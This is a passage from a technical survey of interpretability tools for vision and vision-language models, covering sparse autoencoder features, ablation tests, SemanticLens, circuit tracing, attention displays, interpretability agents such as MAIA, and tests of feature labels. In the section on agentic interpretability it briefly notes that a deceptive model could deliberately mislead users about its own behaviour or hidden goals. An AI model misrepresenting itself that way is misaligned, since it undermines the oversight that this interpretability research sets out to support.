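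The few features on screen may also be a small part of what is active. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on a version of CLIP and found more than 500 active features per patch, compared with the usual 12 to 74 per token for GPT-2 Small, a language model. When they allowed only 64 or 128 active features, some still had several meanings, so sparse autoencoders reduce the problem of polysemantic neurons but don't remove it.

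### Testing a feature by switching it off

The images of blue feathers suggest that CLIP detects blue feathers in the photo, but they don't show that this affects the label. To test that, Stevens and colleagues change the feature and run the rest of the model:

1. Encode the activations x as features f and calculate the reconstruction x̂.
2. Calculate the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.
3. Change one or more of the features, which gives f′.
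4. Calculate a new reconstruction x̂′ from f′.
5. Add back the error, which gives x′ = x̂′ + e.
6. Compare the model's output for x′ with its output for x.

For example, a layer might have only two activations, x = (2.1, 0.8), which an autoencoder describes with the features f = (2, 1). If the first feature's direction is (1, 0), the second's is (0, 1), and the offset is zero, the reconstruction is (2, 1) and the error is (0.1, −0.2). If the rest of the model computes the score 3x₁ − x₂, the original score is 6.3 − 0.8 = 5.5.

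Setting the first feature to zero gives f′ = (0, 1) and a new reconstruction of (0, 1). Adding back the error gives x′ = (0.1, 0.8), and the score becomes 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. The score has fallen by 6, which is the feature's old value (2) times its weight (3).

Without step 5, the score would have fallen by 6.5 to −1. The extra 0.5 would have come from replacing the real activations with an imperfect copy rather than from removing the feature. In a real model, this copying error alone might change the label.

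However, adding back the error can leave part of the concept in the activations. The first activation is still 0.1 after the feature is removed, because the autoencoder captured only 2.0 of the original 2.1. If an autoencoder captures a concept poorly, much of the concept stays in the error and is added back. An unchanged label is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the concept.

Stevens and colleagues tried this on a classifier for 200 bird species, built on CLIP, that was right about 80% of the time. Turning down one feature changed the label in each of these examples:

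| Bird in the photo | Feature turned down | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace on the chest | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

The specific new labels are better evidence than the label change alone. A gray kingbird resembles a tropical kingbird without the yellow chest, and a Wilson's warbler lacks the Canada warbler's necklace. Random damage to the activations would be unlikely to produce such suitable replacements four times. But these are chosen examples, and Stevens and colleagues don't report how often turning down an unrelated feature also changes the label.

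The second demo by Stevens and colleagues uses DINOv2 to label every patch of a photo, for example as sand, water or grass. The user marks some sand, and the tool finds a feature whose top images show sand. Stevens and colleagues turned that feature down in every patch, not only the marked ones. The labels on the sandy patches changed to "earth, ground" and "water", while those on the other patches, which serve as a comparison, hardly changed.

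An experiment can also correct a feature's name. Turning down a feature that seemed to represent cars removed all the cars from the labelled scene but also a van, so "car" was probably too narrow a name.

### The Brazil feature

Stevens and colleagues also used the features to compare the two models. One CLIP feature activates for the cityscape of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana Beach, which have little in common visually. It does not activate for Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag.

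They then searched for a similar feature in DINOv2 and found one that activated for the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photos that activated it most strongly showed lamps. Someone who had looked only at the Brazilian pictures could easily have named it "Brazil". Before naming a feature, it therefore helps to check both that it activates for images of the concept and that the images that activate it most strongly show that concept.

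They also found CLIP features for Germany and the United States, and one for accidents that activated for car crashes, plane crashes and cartoon collisions. They found nothing comparable in DINOv2 and attribute the difference to CLIP's training with language. This is plausible because captions often name the country or event in a photo. But they searched manually and used only one autoencoder per model. DINOv2 might represent Brazil with a combination of features, or its autoencoder might have missed a feature that the model has.

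### Searching a model with words

SemanticLens lets the user find a feature by typing a word, whereas marking patches requires a photo that contains the feature. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool gives each of a model's components an embedding. A component is usually a neuron, but the method also works for features from a sparse autoencoder.

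For component k, the system collects the images that activate it most and crops each to the part that matters for the activation. A second model, F, such as CLIP, turns each crop into an embedding. The component's own embedding is the average:

ϑₖ = (1/m) Σ F(xᵢ)

where x₁ to xₘ are the crops. In experiments with ImageNet, 30 images were enough for a stable average.

CLIP can compare text with images, so the system can embed a typed word in the same way and compare it with every component. The score is

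s(t, ϑₖ) − s(t₀, ϑₖ)

where s is cosine similarity, t is the embedding of the typed word and t₀ is the embedding of an empty text. Suppose neuron A has a similarity of 0.31 to "watermark" and 0.27 to the empty text, while neuron B has 0.28 and 0.20. A is closer to the word, but B wins by 0.08 to 0.04, because A is nearly as close to a text with no content.

These embeddings are another model's representation of the images that activate a component. If a neuron responds to grass but all its top images show oxen in fields, CLIP may place it near "ox". Averaging also causes problems for polysemantic neurons. If half of a neuron's top images show cats and the other half show cars, its embedding falls somewhere in between and may match neither word well.

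The main screen, the Concept Map, uses UMAP to place components with similar embeddings near each other. A search colours the matching components, and the colours blend where several searches overlap. Labarta and colleagues searched ResNet50 for "pasta". The best match was a neuron for carbonara, which scored 1.00, followed by neighbours such as a neuron for dough, which scored 0.74. The tool probably rescales the scores so that the best match gets 1.00, because text and image embeddings are rarely that similar. If so, the best match for something the network had never learned would also score 1.00, and the user would have to look at that neuron's images to notice the mismatch.

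Dreyer and colleagues found more troubling associations in a version of ResNet50. When they searched for "person", the two closest neurons represented hijabs and dark skin. The network also used the dark-skin neuron to recognise steel drums. Some of the neurons that mattered for the label "ox" represented palm trees, carts and Indian people, which often appear in the training photos of oxen.

They then checked this last result outside the tool by generating pictures without oxen. The network's "ox" score easily separated real photos of oxen from pictures with only palm trees, only a cart or only an Indian person. When a picture contained all three, "ox" was among the network's top five labels more than half the time. The neurons' names had therefore helped them predict a mistake on new images, which is stronger evidence than a convincing map.

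### Steering and repair

On a second screen in SemanticLens, the user selects an image and the tool ranks the components by their contribution to its prediction. The user can then raise or lower any component with a slider. Labarta and colleagues used this slider to switch off the text component behind the misclassified melanoma.

The slider multiplies a component's activation by at most two, so a component at zero stays at zero. A user can test whether the text component caused this mistake, but can't activate it in a photo without text to see whether the same mistake appears. The method of Stevens and colleagues allows this because the user can set a feature to any value.

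Correcting one prediction is also much easier than repairing a model. Dreyer and colleagues searched another skin-lesion classifier for features that should not affect a diagnosis and found neurons for rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin. Removing 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer slightly raised accuracy on images without such artefacts, but the classifier remained highly sensitive to them. Adding a red tint still lowered its accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%. Retraining the classifier on images with artificially added artefacts worked much better. The remaining neurons probably carried enough of the same information to affect the result. A user who tests one neuron on one image could easily miss this.

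Dreyer and colleagues tested automatic measures of how clear a neuron's example images are against the judgments of more than 200 online participants, and the two agreed well. Labarta and colleagues list the effect of interactive systems on users' understanding as a question for future work.

### Naming neurons while reading mammograms

*An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning* (Lu and Perer, 2022) proposes having radiologists name neurons a few at a time as they work, because naming every neuron in advance would take a radiologist many hours. Lu and Perer trained a convolutional network to separate suspicious patches of mammograms from normal ones, using 9,420 patches, half of them from areas that radiologists had circled.

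The system divides a new mammogram into patches and lists the suspicious ones. When the radiologist clicks on a patch, an enlarged version appears with the network's score and a map of where the most active neuron responds. If this map misses something that looks important, the radiologist draws a region around it. The system compares the drawn region A with the area B where each neuron in the last convolutional layer is highly active:

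IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This measure, called intersection over union (IoU), divides the overlap by the total area the two cover. If the radiologist draws a region of 100 pixels and a neuron is highly active on 150 pixels, 50 of them inside the region, the total area is 200 pixels and the IoU is 0.25. This is above the threshold of 0.2, so the neuron counts as a match even though it is highly active on only half the region.

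Matching neurons appear as larger dots on a scatter plot. The radiologist clicks on them, checks whether their top images have something in common and, if they do, names them as a group. The report on each new patch uses these names in two bar charts. One shows how strongly the neurons with each name respond to the patch, and the other how much their active areas overlap with the region the radiologist has drawn. The report becomes more detailed as the radiologist names more neurons.

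The report describes what the named neurons detect, which may differ from what decided the prediction. The system never changes a neuron and reruns the network, so a neuron could respond precisely to a mass and still have little effect on the score. The naming is also biased, because radiologists look for neurons that match features they already consider important. If the network relies on a scanner marking that nobody thinks to outline, the neurons that detect it stay unnamed and never appear in the report.

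Lu and Perer acknowledge that the system lacks extensive evaluation. They say it is critical to find out whether users feel the model has become more transparent.

### Tracing connections between features

Switching off a feature can show that it affects the output, but not which other features it acts through. *Zoom In* (2020) proposed studying the connections between neurons to find meaningful algorithms, or circuits, inside vision models. The car neuron built from wheel and window detectors is a small example.

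Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, extended this approach to Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google that takes images and text. Each of the model's 34 language layers contains an MLP, a sublayer that transforms the activations at each position separately. The paper uses transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activations at one point in the model. Each transcoder uses at most 48 active features at a time. When every MLP is replaced with its transcoder, researchers can follow the calculation from feature to feature in the resulting model.

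For a given image and prompt, the contribution of feature s to a later feature t is

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection between the two. Suppose a "planet" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a "Mars" feature. It contributes 3. If another feature contributes −0.5 and there are no others, the input to the Mars feature is 2.5. Repeating this for all active features gives a graph that leads from the image and the prompt to the answer.

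Attention determines how information moves between positions in the model, and the contributions add up like this only because the method freezes attention at its values for that prompt. The graph therefore applies to one image and one prompt, and it doesn't explain why the model attended to some positions rather than others.

Yang and colleagues gave the model a photo of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet". In the resulting graph, a general visual feature for planets led to more specific ones and finally to a feature that combined the look of Mars with the word. Across their examples, features that combined visual and verbal meaning appeared only from about layer 20 onward. The photo also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although it showed neither.

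They tested the Mars circuit by suppressing its visual features in the middle layers and activating the corresponding ones from a photo of Earth. The later features and the answer both changed to ones related to Earth. Steering a single feature usually tests only its effect on the final answer. A traced circuit also predicts how the intermediate features should change, so an experiment can contradict it in more ways.

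Tracing can also suggest why a model made a mistake. Gemma answered "five" when shown an image of a hand with six fingers. Yang and colleagues found a path from the visual appearance of a hand to features for the number five, and no feature for six in the graph. The model has features that respond to groups of three objects in other images, so it can represent some counts. Here it seems to have answered from what hands usually look like instead of counting. Tracing didn't show whether the part of the model that first processes the image did not encode the sixth finger or later layers did not use that information. A developer would need to fix a different part of the model in each case.

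This is still far from a tool that responds to a click. Computing one graph for a simple question takes about 20 minutes on an H100, a powerful data-centre processor. Finding images and text that show what its roughly 1,000 features respond to takes another 20 hours of processor time. Experts then interpret the features and group similar ones by hand. The heatmaps meant to show them which part of an image a feature responds to sometimes miss the relevant area.

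Yang and colleagues also ran their interventions on the version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so the switch to Earth in the Mars experiment is direct evidence only about that version. Repeating the intervention on the original Gemma would show whether its answer changes in the same way. Stevens and colleagues, by contrast, add back the reconstruction error so that the rest of the model receives its original activations apart from the chosen change.

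## Tools that combine text, images and charts and run new analyses

A developer investigating a mistake like Gemma's wrong finger count may want to know which part of the image the model used, how much the wording of the question mattered and what the model computed between the input and its answer. Some tools show all of this on one screen, where clicking a word or image patch updates several displays at once. Others accept a question in ordinary language and then choose or write an analysis to answer it, so users can request analyses the designers didn't plan.

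### Attention between words and patches

*VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an interactive display of attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a transformer. In a vision-language model, each position holds an image patch or a word (or part of one). Every layer has several attention heads. For each position i, a head gives every position j a weight:

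αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the head calculates from the activations at positions i and j, and m runs over all positions. The weights for position i add up to 1. The head also calculates a list vⱼ for every position j, multiplies each list by its weight and adds up the results. This sum helps update the activations at position i.

When the user clicks on a word or an image patch, VL-InterpreT colours every patch and word by its attention weight for that selection. There are too many attention heads to inspect one by one, so a grid summarises them with one cell per head, coloured by a statistic the user chooses, such as the average attention between words and patches.

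One demonstration used a film scene of a little girl running towards a couple in a garden. Aflalo and colleagues used the grid to find the head with the highest average attention between words and patches, which was in layer 11. This head highlighted the plants in the image for the word "plants" and the girl for the tag that stood for her. A separate map places words and patches with similar activations close together. Clicking on "plants" in this map also finds the closest matching patch from 100 stored examples. In layer 11, that patch showed plants in a different scene.

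This is fairly good evidence that the model links the word with the appearance of plants, but not that the plants affected its answer. Even within one head, a high weight doesn't guarantee a large effect. Suppose a head gives one patch a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the relevant numbers in their v lists are 0.1 and 5. The first patch then contributes 0.09 and the second 0.5, although the heatmap would show the first as nine times as important.

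Aflalo and colleagues also looked at wrong answers. In one example, the model was asked about the colour of an outfit and answered "white", and the heatmap highlighted white feathers instead of the maroon dress. The model may well have mistaken the feathers for the outfit. Recolouring the feathers would test this, but the original tool only displayed saved results for its 100 examples. A later version runs the model live, so users can edit the image or text and see how the attention changes.

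### Three displays for one answer

*LVLM-Interpret* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) is a similar tool for the vision-language model LLaVA. The user uploads an image, asks a question in a chat window and selects a word in the answer. The tool can then show three things about that word.

The simplest option is raw attention, the weights from one head in one layer. The user can also select image patches to see the attention weights from each word of the answer to those patches.

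The relevancy map combines many layers. The method starts from the selected word and passes scores back layer by layer until every patch and question word has a score for its contribution. A patch can therefore score highly without much direct attention from the answer, for example if its information reached the answer through another patch.

The causal display uses a method called CLEANN to search for a small set of patches that would change the answer if they were masked. For the answer "The man's shirt is yellow", it starts with the 50 patches that have the highest attention for "yellow". It then uses the last layer's attention weights to find which of these patches are still related to the word after accounting for the others. Suppose a patch on the collar and one on the sleeve both have high attention, but the collar's link to "yellow" disappears after accounting for the sleeve. The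 collar has no direct connection to the word in the resulting graph, although it is bright on the attention heatmap. CLEANN searches the patches nearest to the word first and gradually widens the search. The user can enlarge or shrink the set.

This display predicts what masking would do from a single layer's attention weights, so it doesn't test a cause, despite its name. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues don't report masking the patches to check the predictions. By the last layer, a patch's position also contains information from elsewhere in the image, so masking the pixels there may have a different effect from the predicted one. When the three displays disagree, the most direct check is to edit the image and ask the question again, which the tool allows.

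Two of their examples show how useful such edits are. Given the same photo of a garbage truck, LLaVA said the truck's door was open or closed depending on how the question was worded. The relevancy scores were higher for the question's words than for the image. In the other example, about a shirt, the image scored higher, and the answer changed correctly when the researchers recoloured the shirt purple or green.

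The contradictory answers in the truck example are enough to prove that the wording mattered. The relevancy scores would be more useful as a warning about a single answer if a low image score usually meant that different wording would change the answer, but two examples can't show how often this is true.

Tools like this also take work to adapt to new models. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues say theirs works with any vision-language model built on a transformer language model. But in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that it and other toolkits each support only one model. Their own toolkit, VLM-Lens, extracts activations from 16 models and more than 30 variants. Users run it through configuration files, but an interactive display could use the data it extracts.

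### Explaining charts in words

Heatmaps, grids and graphs are hard to read without training. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) uses a vision-language model to describe such charts in plain text. ELIA explains a language model, OLMo-2, but the same approach could describe charts about image models.

ELIA has three pages. The first shows a heatmap of how much each word of the prompt influenced each word of the output. The second compares the prompt's activations with averages for different kinds of task, such as translation or naming capitals, and plots them in three dimensions. The third traces a circuit of learned features, much like the graphs for Gemma. On each page, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B writes an explanation based on an image of the chart and a list of its main data points.

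ELIA then checks this text. Qwen splits its own explanation into separate claims, and a program compares numerical claims, such as which layer had the highest activation, with the data behind the chart. For vaguer claims, Qwen judges whether they are plausible given the data. In Eidt and Feldhus's tests, 628 of 667 claims (94%) passed. Claims about the heatmaps had the lowest pass rate, at about 89%.

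These figures measure whether the text matches the chart, and a text can accurately describe a misleading chart. Some of the checks were also lenient. Qwen approved a claim that early layers "dissect and encode the fundamental elements" of the text on the grounds that this is a well-established general principle. That may be true of most language models, but the check should have tested whether the data showed it for this prompt. Eidt and Feldhus provide separate evidence for the circuits. Removing the features and paths they had identified changed the output's probability much more than removing random ones.

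Eighteen undergraduate computer science students tested ELIA, most of whom had little or moderate experience with language models. Each student used all three pages, rated them and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. The students liked the task map and the circuit page significantly better than the heatmap page. Their median rating was 5 out of 5 for the clarity of the three-dimensional plot and 3 for the heatmap's ease of use.

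Novices answered 95% of the questions correctly, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score (0.30) was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that ELIA helped close the gap between novices and experts. However, nobody answered the questions without the generated text, so the study can't show that the text helped. The questions may have been easy, and 18 people are too few to rule out a real effect of experience. Students also often relied on the person running the session for context, which would have helped novices most.

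Eidt and Feldhus also report that the students clearly preferred interactive displays to static ones. But the pages showed different analyses, and the unpopular heatmap was interactive too, so the students may have preferred the other pages for their content.

### Agents that run their own experiments

ELIA writes about analyses that its designers chose, while the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent (MAIA) also designs the analyses. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA as an agent, a program in which an AI model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result before choosing the next. MAIA uses GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision-language model from 2023. A user might ask it to describe a particular neuron in CLIP, or to find out when a classifier fails to recognise labradors.

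MAIA answers by writing short Python programs that combine a few tools. They can:

- find the 15 images in a dataset that activate a neuron most strongly
- generate new images from a text description
- edit an image according to an instruction
- measure the neuron's activation and highlight the area that caused it
- ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing about the experiment so far, what a set of images has in common.

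MAIA usually starts with the images that activate a neuron most strongly. If many of them show bow ties, for example, it can generate images of a pet and a child wearing bow ties to see whether the neuron responds to both, then replace a bow tie with a plain shirt and measure the activation again. It revises its description after each result. The designers provided the tools but did not specify the experiments, so the same system can answer many different questions.

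Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA's descriptions of 100 neurons in each of three vision models. They compared MAIA with MILAN, an older method that labels a neuron from the images that activate it most, without further experiments. Eight interpretability researchers also described a quarter of the neurons using MAIA's tools. Online participants then read a description and chose which of four sets of images activated the neuron strongly, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

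| Model | MILAN's descriptions | MAIA's descriptions | Researchers' descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

In this direct test of understanding, MAIA's descriptions helped more than MILAN's for all three models, but the researchers' descriptions beat MAIA's by 4 to 14 percentage points. This result is less favorable to MAIA than the paper's summary, which calls it comparable to human experts. The summary is based partly on a different measure, the average activation for images generated from each description. On that measure, MAIA matched the researchers for CLIP and DINO but not for ResNet-152. CLIP-Dissect, another method that doesn't run experiments, scored close to MAIA for ResNet-152 (3.37 against 3.50) and CLIP (3.36 against 3.41), but much lower for DINO (0.44 against 1.93). The benefit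 of experimenting therefore seems to depend on the model.

MAIA's findings can also help repair a model. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a classifier on four dog breeds, each of which usually appeared against a particular background, then tested it with the backgrounds switched. They had MAIA judge which of 50 neurons responded to a single breed regardless of background. It selected 22, and a classifier built on these was 83.7% accurate, compared with 77.9% for all 50 and 73.1% for the original network. A standard statistical method for choosing 22 neurons reached 75.7%, or 86.5% when its training data had balanced backgrounds.

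Rott Shaham and colleagues say that people still need to supervise MAIA. The image editor sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much, which led MAIA to wrong conclusions. MAIA also showed confirmation bias. In one case, a generated underwater picture activated a neuron more strongly than any real photo had, and MAIA stopped experimenting and gave a description that fitted only that picture. Users can see both problems in the log of experiments, but not in the final description.

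*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with the newer GPT-4o. Describing 100 neurons cost about $65 in one network and $116 in another. The first run produced no description for about 10 neurons in the first network and 20 in the second, so they needed a second run. GPT-4V and GPT-4o are now several generations old, so a current agent would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

### Does more experimenting help?

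Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, tried to reduce confirmation bias by making their agent test its own conclusions. In one example, the agent concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears mainly in educational settings. A separate language model then wrote descriptions of teddy bears in and out of such settings, and an image generator turned them into pictures, which the classifier scored. If the two groups' scores are too similar, the agent starts another round of experiments. In this example, pictures of children playing with the bears scored highest, so the agent revised its explanation. Most runs stopped after two to four rounds.

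The researchers built 130 test classifiers, each with a known weakness, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds away from the beach. The agent's explanations predicted the classifiers' behaviour better with each round, and better than those of an agent like MAIA. Some improvement was to be expected, because the agent checks itself with a score very similar to the one used in this test. In a more independent test, a language model compared the explanations with the true weakness and preferred the new agent's explanation about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

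The self-test made a bigger difference when a classifier relied on two attributes at once, such as a bench detector that responded only to wooden benches on a beach. The new agent found both attributes in four of five such classifiers, while the MAIA-style agent did so in none. When either attribute was enough, the new agent found both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding one that worked. It also did worse with unusual weaknesses, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly to aprons worn by men, which suggests the agent's expectations influenced which explanations it tried.

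On real models, the agent reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly from classroom backgrounds and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Relying on crosswalks could be a serious problem in a self-driving car. A developer could check the finding with photos of people crossing the road where there is no crosswalk.

Studies of language models have had mixed results with repeated testing. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) found that a few rounds of testing produced better descriptions of learned features than standard automatic methods did. But Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found no consistent benefit. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, tried to explain circuit components that researchers had already described in six published analyses.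 It made an average of 14 tool calls per component, yet matched the published explanations about as well as the same model did when given one fixed set of results.

Haklay and colleagues give reasons to distrust the comparison. Claude seemed to have memorised at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial cues. If a model can already give the expected answer, experiments can't improve its score much. Some published explanations were also doubtful. Researchers had called one attention head a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word just before, but it attended most strongly to that word in only 42% of 150 new examples. Agreement with experts is therefore weaker evidence than correct predictions on new inputs, which the teddy bear test requires.

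### Choosing an analysis from a question

An agent that writes its own experiments is flexible but can make mistakes in their code or design. KnowThyself (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses from a fixed set of established analyses. Like ELIA, it explains language models, and it has modules for displaying attention, examining activations in individual layers and heads, searching the research literature and measuring bias.

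A user might ask how a model's attention works for the word "she" in a sentence. A language model rewrites the question, and a router picks the module whose description has the embedding closest to the question's, in this case the module for layers and heads. Because the user hasn't supplied a sentence, the language model writes one, "Maria went to the library because she needed a book." The module calculates the attention, and the language model explains the resulting chart. If the user then asks whether the model shows gender bias, the system treats this as a new task and sends it to the bias module, which runs a set of test prompts and scores the outputs.

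This saves the user from writing code, but the system makes several choices that affect the answer. Attention in one invented sentence may not be typical, and the system could send a question about why a model is biased to a module that only measures how biased it is. Users should be able to see which module ran and on what input. Prasai and colleagues don't report a user study, and they list support for images and better routing of overlapping tasks as future work.

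### Explanation as a conversation

A model could also help explain itself. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose conversations in which a language model helps users better understand how it behaves. The model should offer useful information without being asked, converse over several turns, and keep track of the user's knowledge and misconceptions. KnowThyself supports conversations of several turns but does little to offer unrequested information or track what the user knows.

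Kim and colleagues' main argument is an analogy with teaching. A good teacher finds out what a student already understands and chooses the next example accordingly, while the writer of a fixed explanation has to guess what the reader knows. They expect this ability to adapt to matter more as models learn things that people don't know. In earlier research, chess grandmasters learned new ideas from the chess program AlphaZero. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that could talk, set puzzles just beyond a player's ability and answer questions about them.

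Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models have little access to the causes of their own behavior, so even an honest model may give a plausible but wrong explanation of itself, and a deceptive one could mislead the user deliberately. They recommend other methods for high-stakes uses such as checking a model for hidden goals. They also suggest questioning a model while researchers change its internal activations, because a false explanation would then have to fit the results of each change.

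MAIA is less prone to this problem because it studies a different model and measures that model's responses. It can still misread its results, though, and its description sounds just as confident when it does. In both cases, it helps to ask for something that can be checked. Kim and colleagues propose testing whether people can predict the model's behaviour on new examples after the conversation, as participants did after reading MAIA's descriptions. Conversations are harder to test this way because every user asks different questions and gets different answers. Researchers can use language models in place of users in early tests, but Kim and colleagues say the real goal is to teach people.

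### What happens after a click

All these tools are more useful if they respond quickly. In the X-SYS blueprint, Labarta and colleagues set a target of about one second, based on research on human-computer interaction, because longer waits interrupt the user's train of thought. Many analyses are far slower. PixelSHAP needs at least 15 seconds per image, and a circuit graph for Gemma takes about 20 minutes.

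X-SYS names four qualities that an interactive explanation system needs. Responsiveness is how quickly it answers, and scalability is how well it handles more users and larger workloads. Traceability means that someone can later find out which model, data and settings produced an explanation. Adaptability means that developers can add a new method or model without rebuilding the rest of the system.

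The blueprint divides the work among five components:

| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Interface services | Display explanations and turn clicks into requests |
| Explanation services | Calculate heatmaps, searches, steering and other explanations |
| Model services | Run the model and provide its activations |
| Data services | Store images, earlier results and records of their versions |
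| Orchestration and governance | Pass requests between the other components, control access and keep logs |

SemanticLens, the tool for searching and steering neurons, follows this plan. The slow part is calculating the neurons' embeddings from their top images, which the system does before anyone uses it. When a user opens the map for ResNet50, the search service loads these embeddings and the model that will convert typed words into embeddings. A search for "pasta" then goes through five steps:

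1. The interface puts the word, the network's identifier and the name of the embedding model into a message and sends it to the search service.
2. The search service converts "pasta" into an embedding.
3. It requests the neurons' stored embeddings from the file service.
4. It compares them with the embedding for "pasta" and returns a score for each matching neuron, along with the highest and lowest scores.
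5. The interface uses these scores to colour the neurons on the map.

If the user clicks on the best match, the carbonara neuron, the system loads the example images from storage. During the search, it only has to calculate the word's embedding and make the comparison. Steering requires running the model again, because which neuron the user will change, and by how much, can't be predicted. This is usually feasible because a single run is much faster than searching a whole dataset for images.

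Results prepared in advance can become outdated. If a developer retrains ResNet50 but doesn't recalculate the embeddings, the map will respond just as quickly but describe the old model. This is one reason results should be traceable to the model that produced them. The search message identifies the network but has no separate field for its version, so users can reliably reproduce an old search only if the identifier changes with every update.

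Labarta and colleagues have applied X-SYS only to SemanticLens, and say they haven't yet shown whether it works for other systems or helps the people who build them. They also don't propose a way to measure the four qualities in realistic use, including how often a system meets the one-second target.

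## Tests of whether the displays describe the model correctly

SemanticLens can quickly find a neuron labeled "carbonara", but the neuron may respond to something other than carbonara. Researchers test such labels by using them to predict activations, looking beyond the images that activate a neuron most strongly, and changing the input or the model and comparing the result with a control. Most of these tests concern neurons and learned features, because users who search for or steer a feature rely on its label being right.

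### Predicting activations from a label

Someone who knows what a feature detects should be able to predict where it will be active in a new image. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, automated this test for sparse autoencoders trained on vision models:

1. A vision-language model divides each image into a 4 by 4 grid and writes a caption for every square.
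2. A language model, Gemma, reads the captions and activations for five images that activate the feature strongly, and writes a label.
3. Gemma then reads the captions for ten other images, five that activate the feature strongly and five chosen at random. It uses the label to predict each square's activation on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and around 0 if they are unrelated.

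For one feature, Gemma's label was green vegetation, including leaves, grass and plants, and it scored 0.76, far above the average. The score makes the label look better than it was. Gemma predicted 8 or 9 for several squares with a real activation of 5, but the score is a correlation, which doesn't penalise predictions that are consistently too high. The label also doesn't mention sky, although one of the squares shown to Gemma before it wrote the label had a caption about blue sky and clouds. That square's activation was 6, the same as for a leaf and higher than for a patch of grass.

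Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions to check that the scores depended on what the images showed. The average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01.

They also gave the task to people, using one feature for bare branches and one for water. Of 21 participants, they kept the 16 who had given a usable description of at least one feature. These participants saw the activations drawn on the images and predicted low, medium or high activation for each square of the new images. They averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, while Gemma scored 0.66 and 0.88. Most participants named both features correctly but found the predictions much harder, so people can name a feature correctly without knowing how it behaves.

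People and Gemma tended to do well on the same images. The correlation between their scores was 0.62, but it came from only 14 images, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. This gives some support for using Gemma in place of people. But branches and water are easy to name, and Gemma may be a worse substitute for features that are harder to name.

Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, the average prediction score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Every autoencoder's reconstruction accounted for at least 89% of the variation in the activations, so accurate reconstruction doesn't mean that people can name the features. Other quality measures didn't match the prediction score either. One rates a feature by how similar its highly activating images are. In the final layer of DINOv2, the original neurons scored slightly higher than the autoencoder's features on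 this measure (0.060 against 0.050) but lower on the prediction test (0.28 against 0.35). A tool that displays a single quality score should therefore specify what the score measures.

A high prediction score is good evidence that a label is useful for images like those in the test. A low score is harder to interpret because the caption may have left out the texture or shape that the feature detects.

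### Which examples help most?

Prediction tests can also show what a tool should display. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) compared text labels, images with high activations, images with low activations, and reconstructions. To make a reconstruction, their method raises or lowers one feature in the model's activations, and a decoder network turns the result back into an image.

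For one bird feature, the example images suggested pale tail feathers, but they were also consistent with a particular tail pose or a bird in flight. Raising the feature turned the tail white in the reconstructions, which suggested that the feature represented colour.

Gu and colleagues tested 1,000 features with five pairs of images each. The two images in a pair were similar overall but activated the feature very differently. GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from OpenAI, saw the evidence and had to choose the image that activated the feature more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows its accuracy for DINOv3 features on two bird datasets, a car dataset and ImageNet.

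| Evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text label | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| High-activation images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| High-activation images and reconstructions | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| High- and low-activation images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of picture | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

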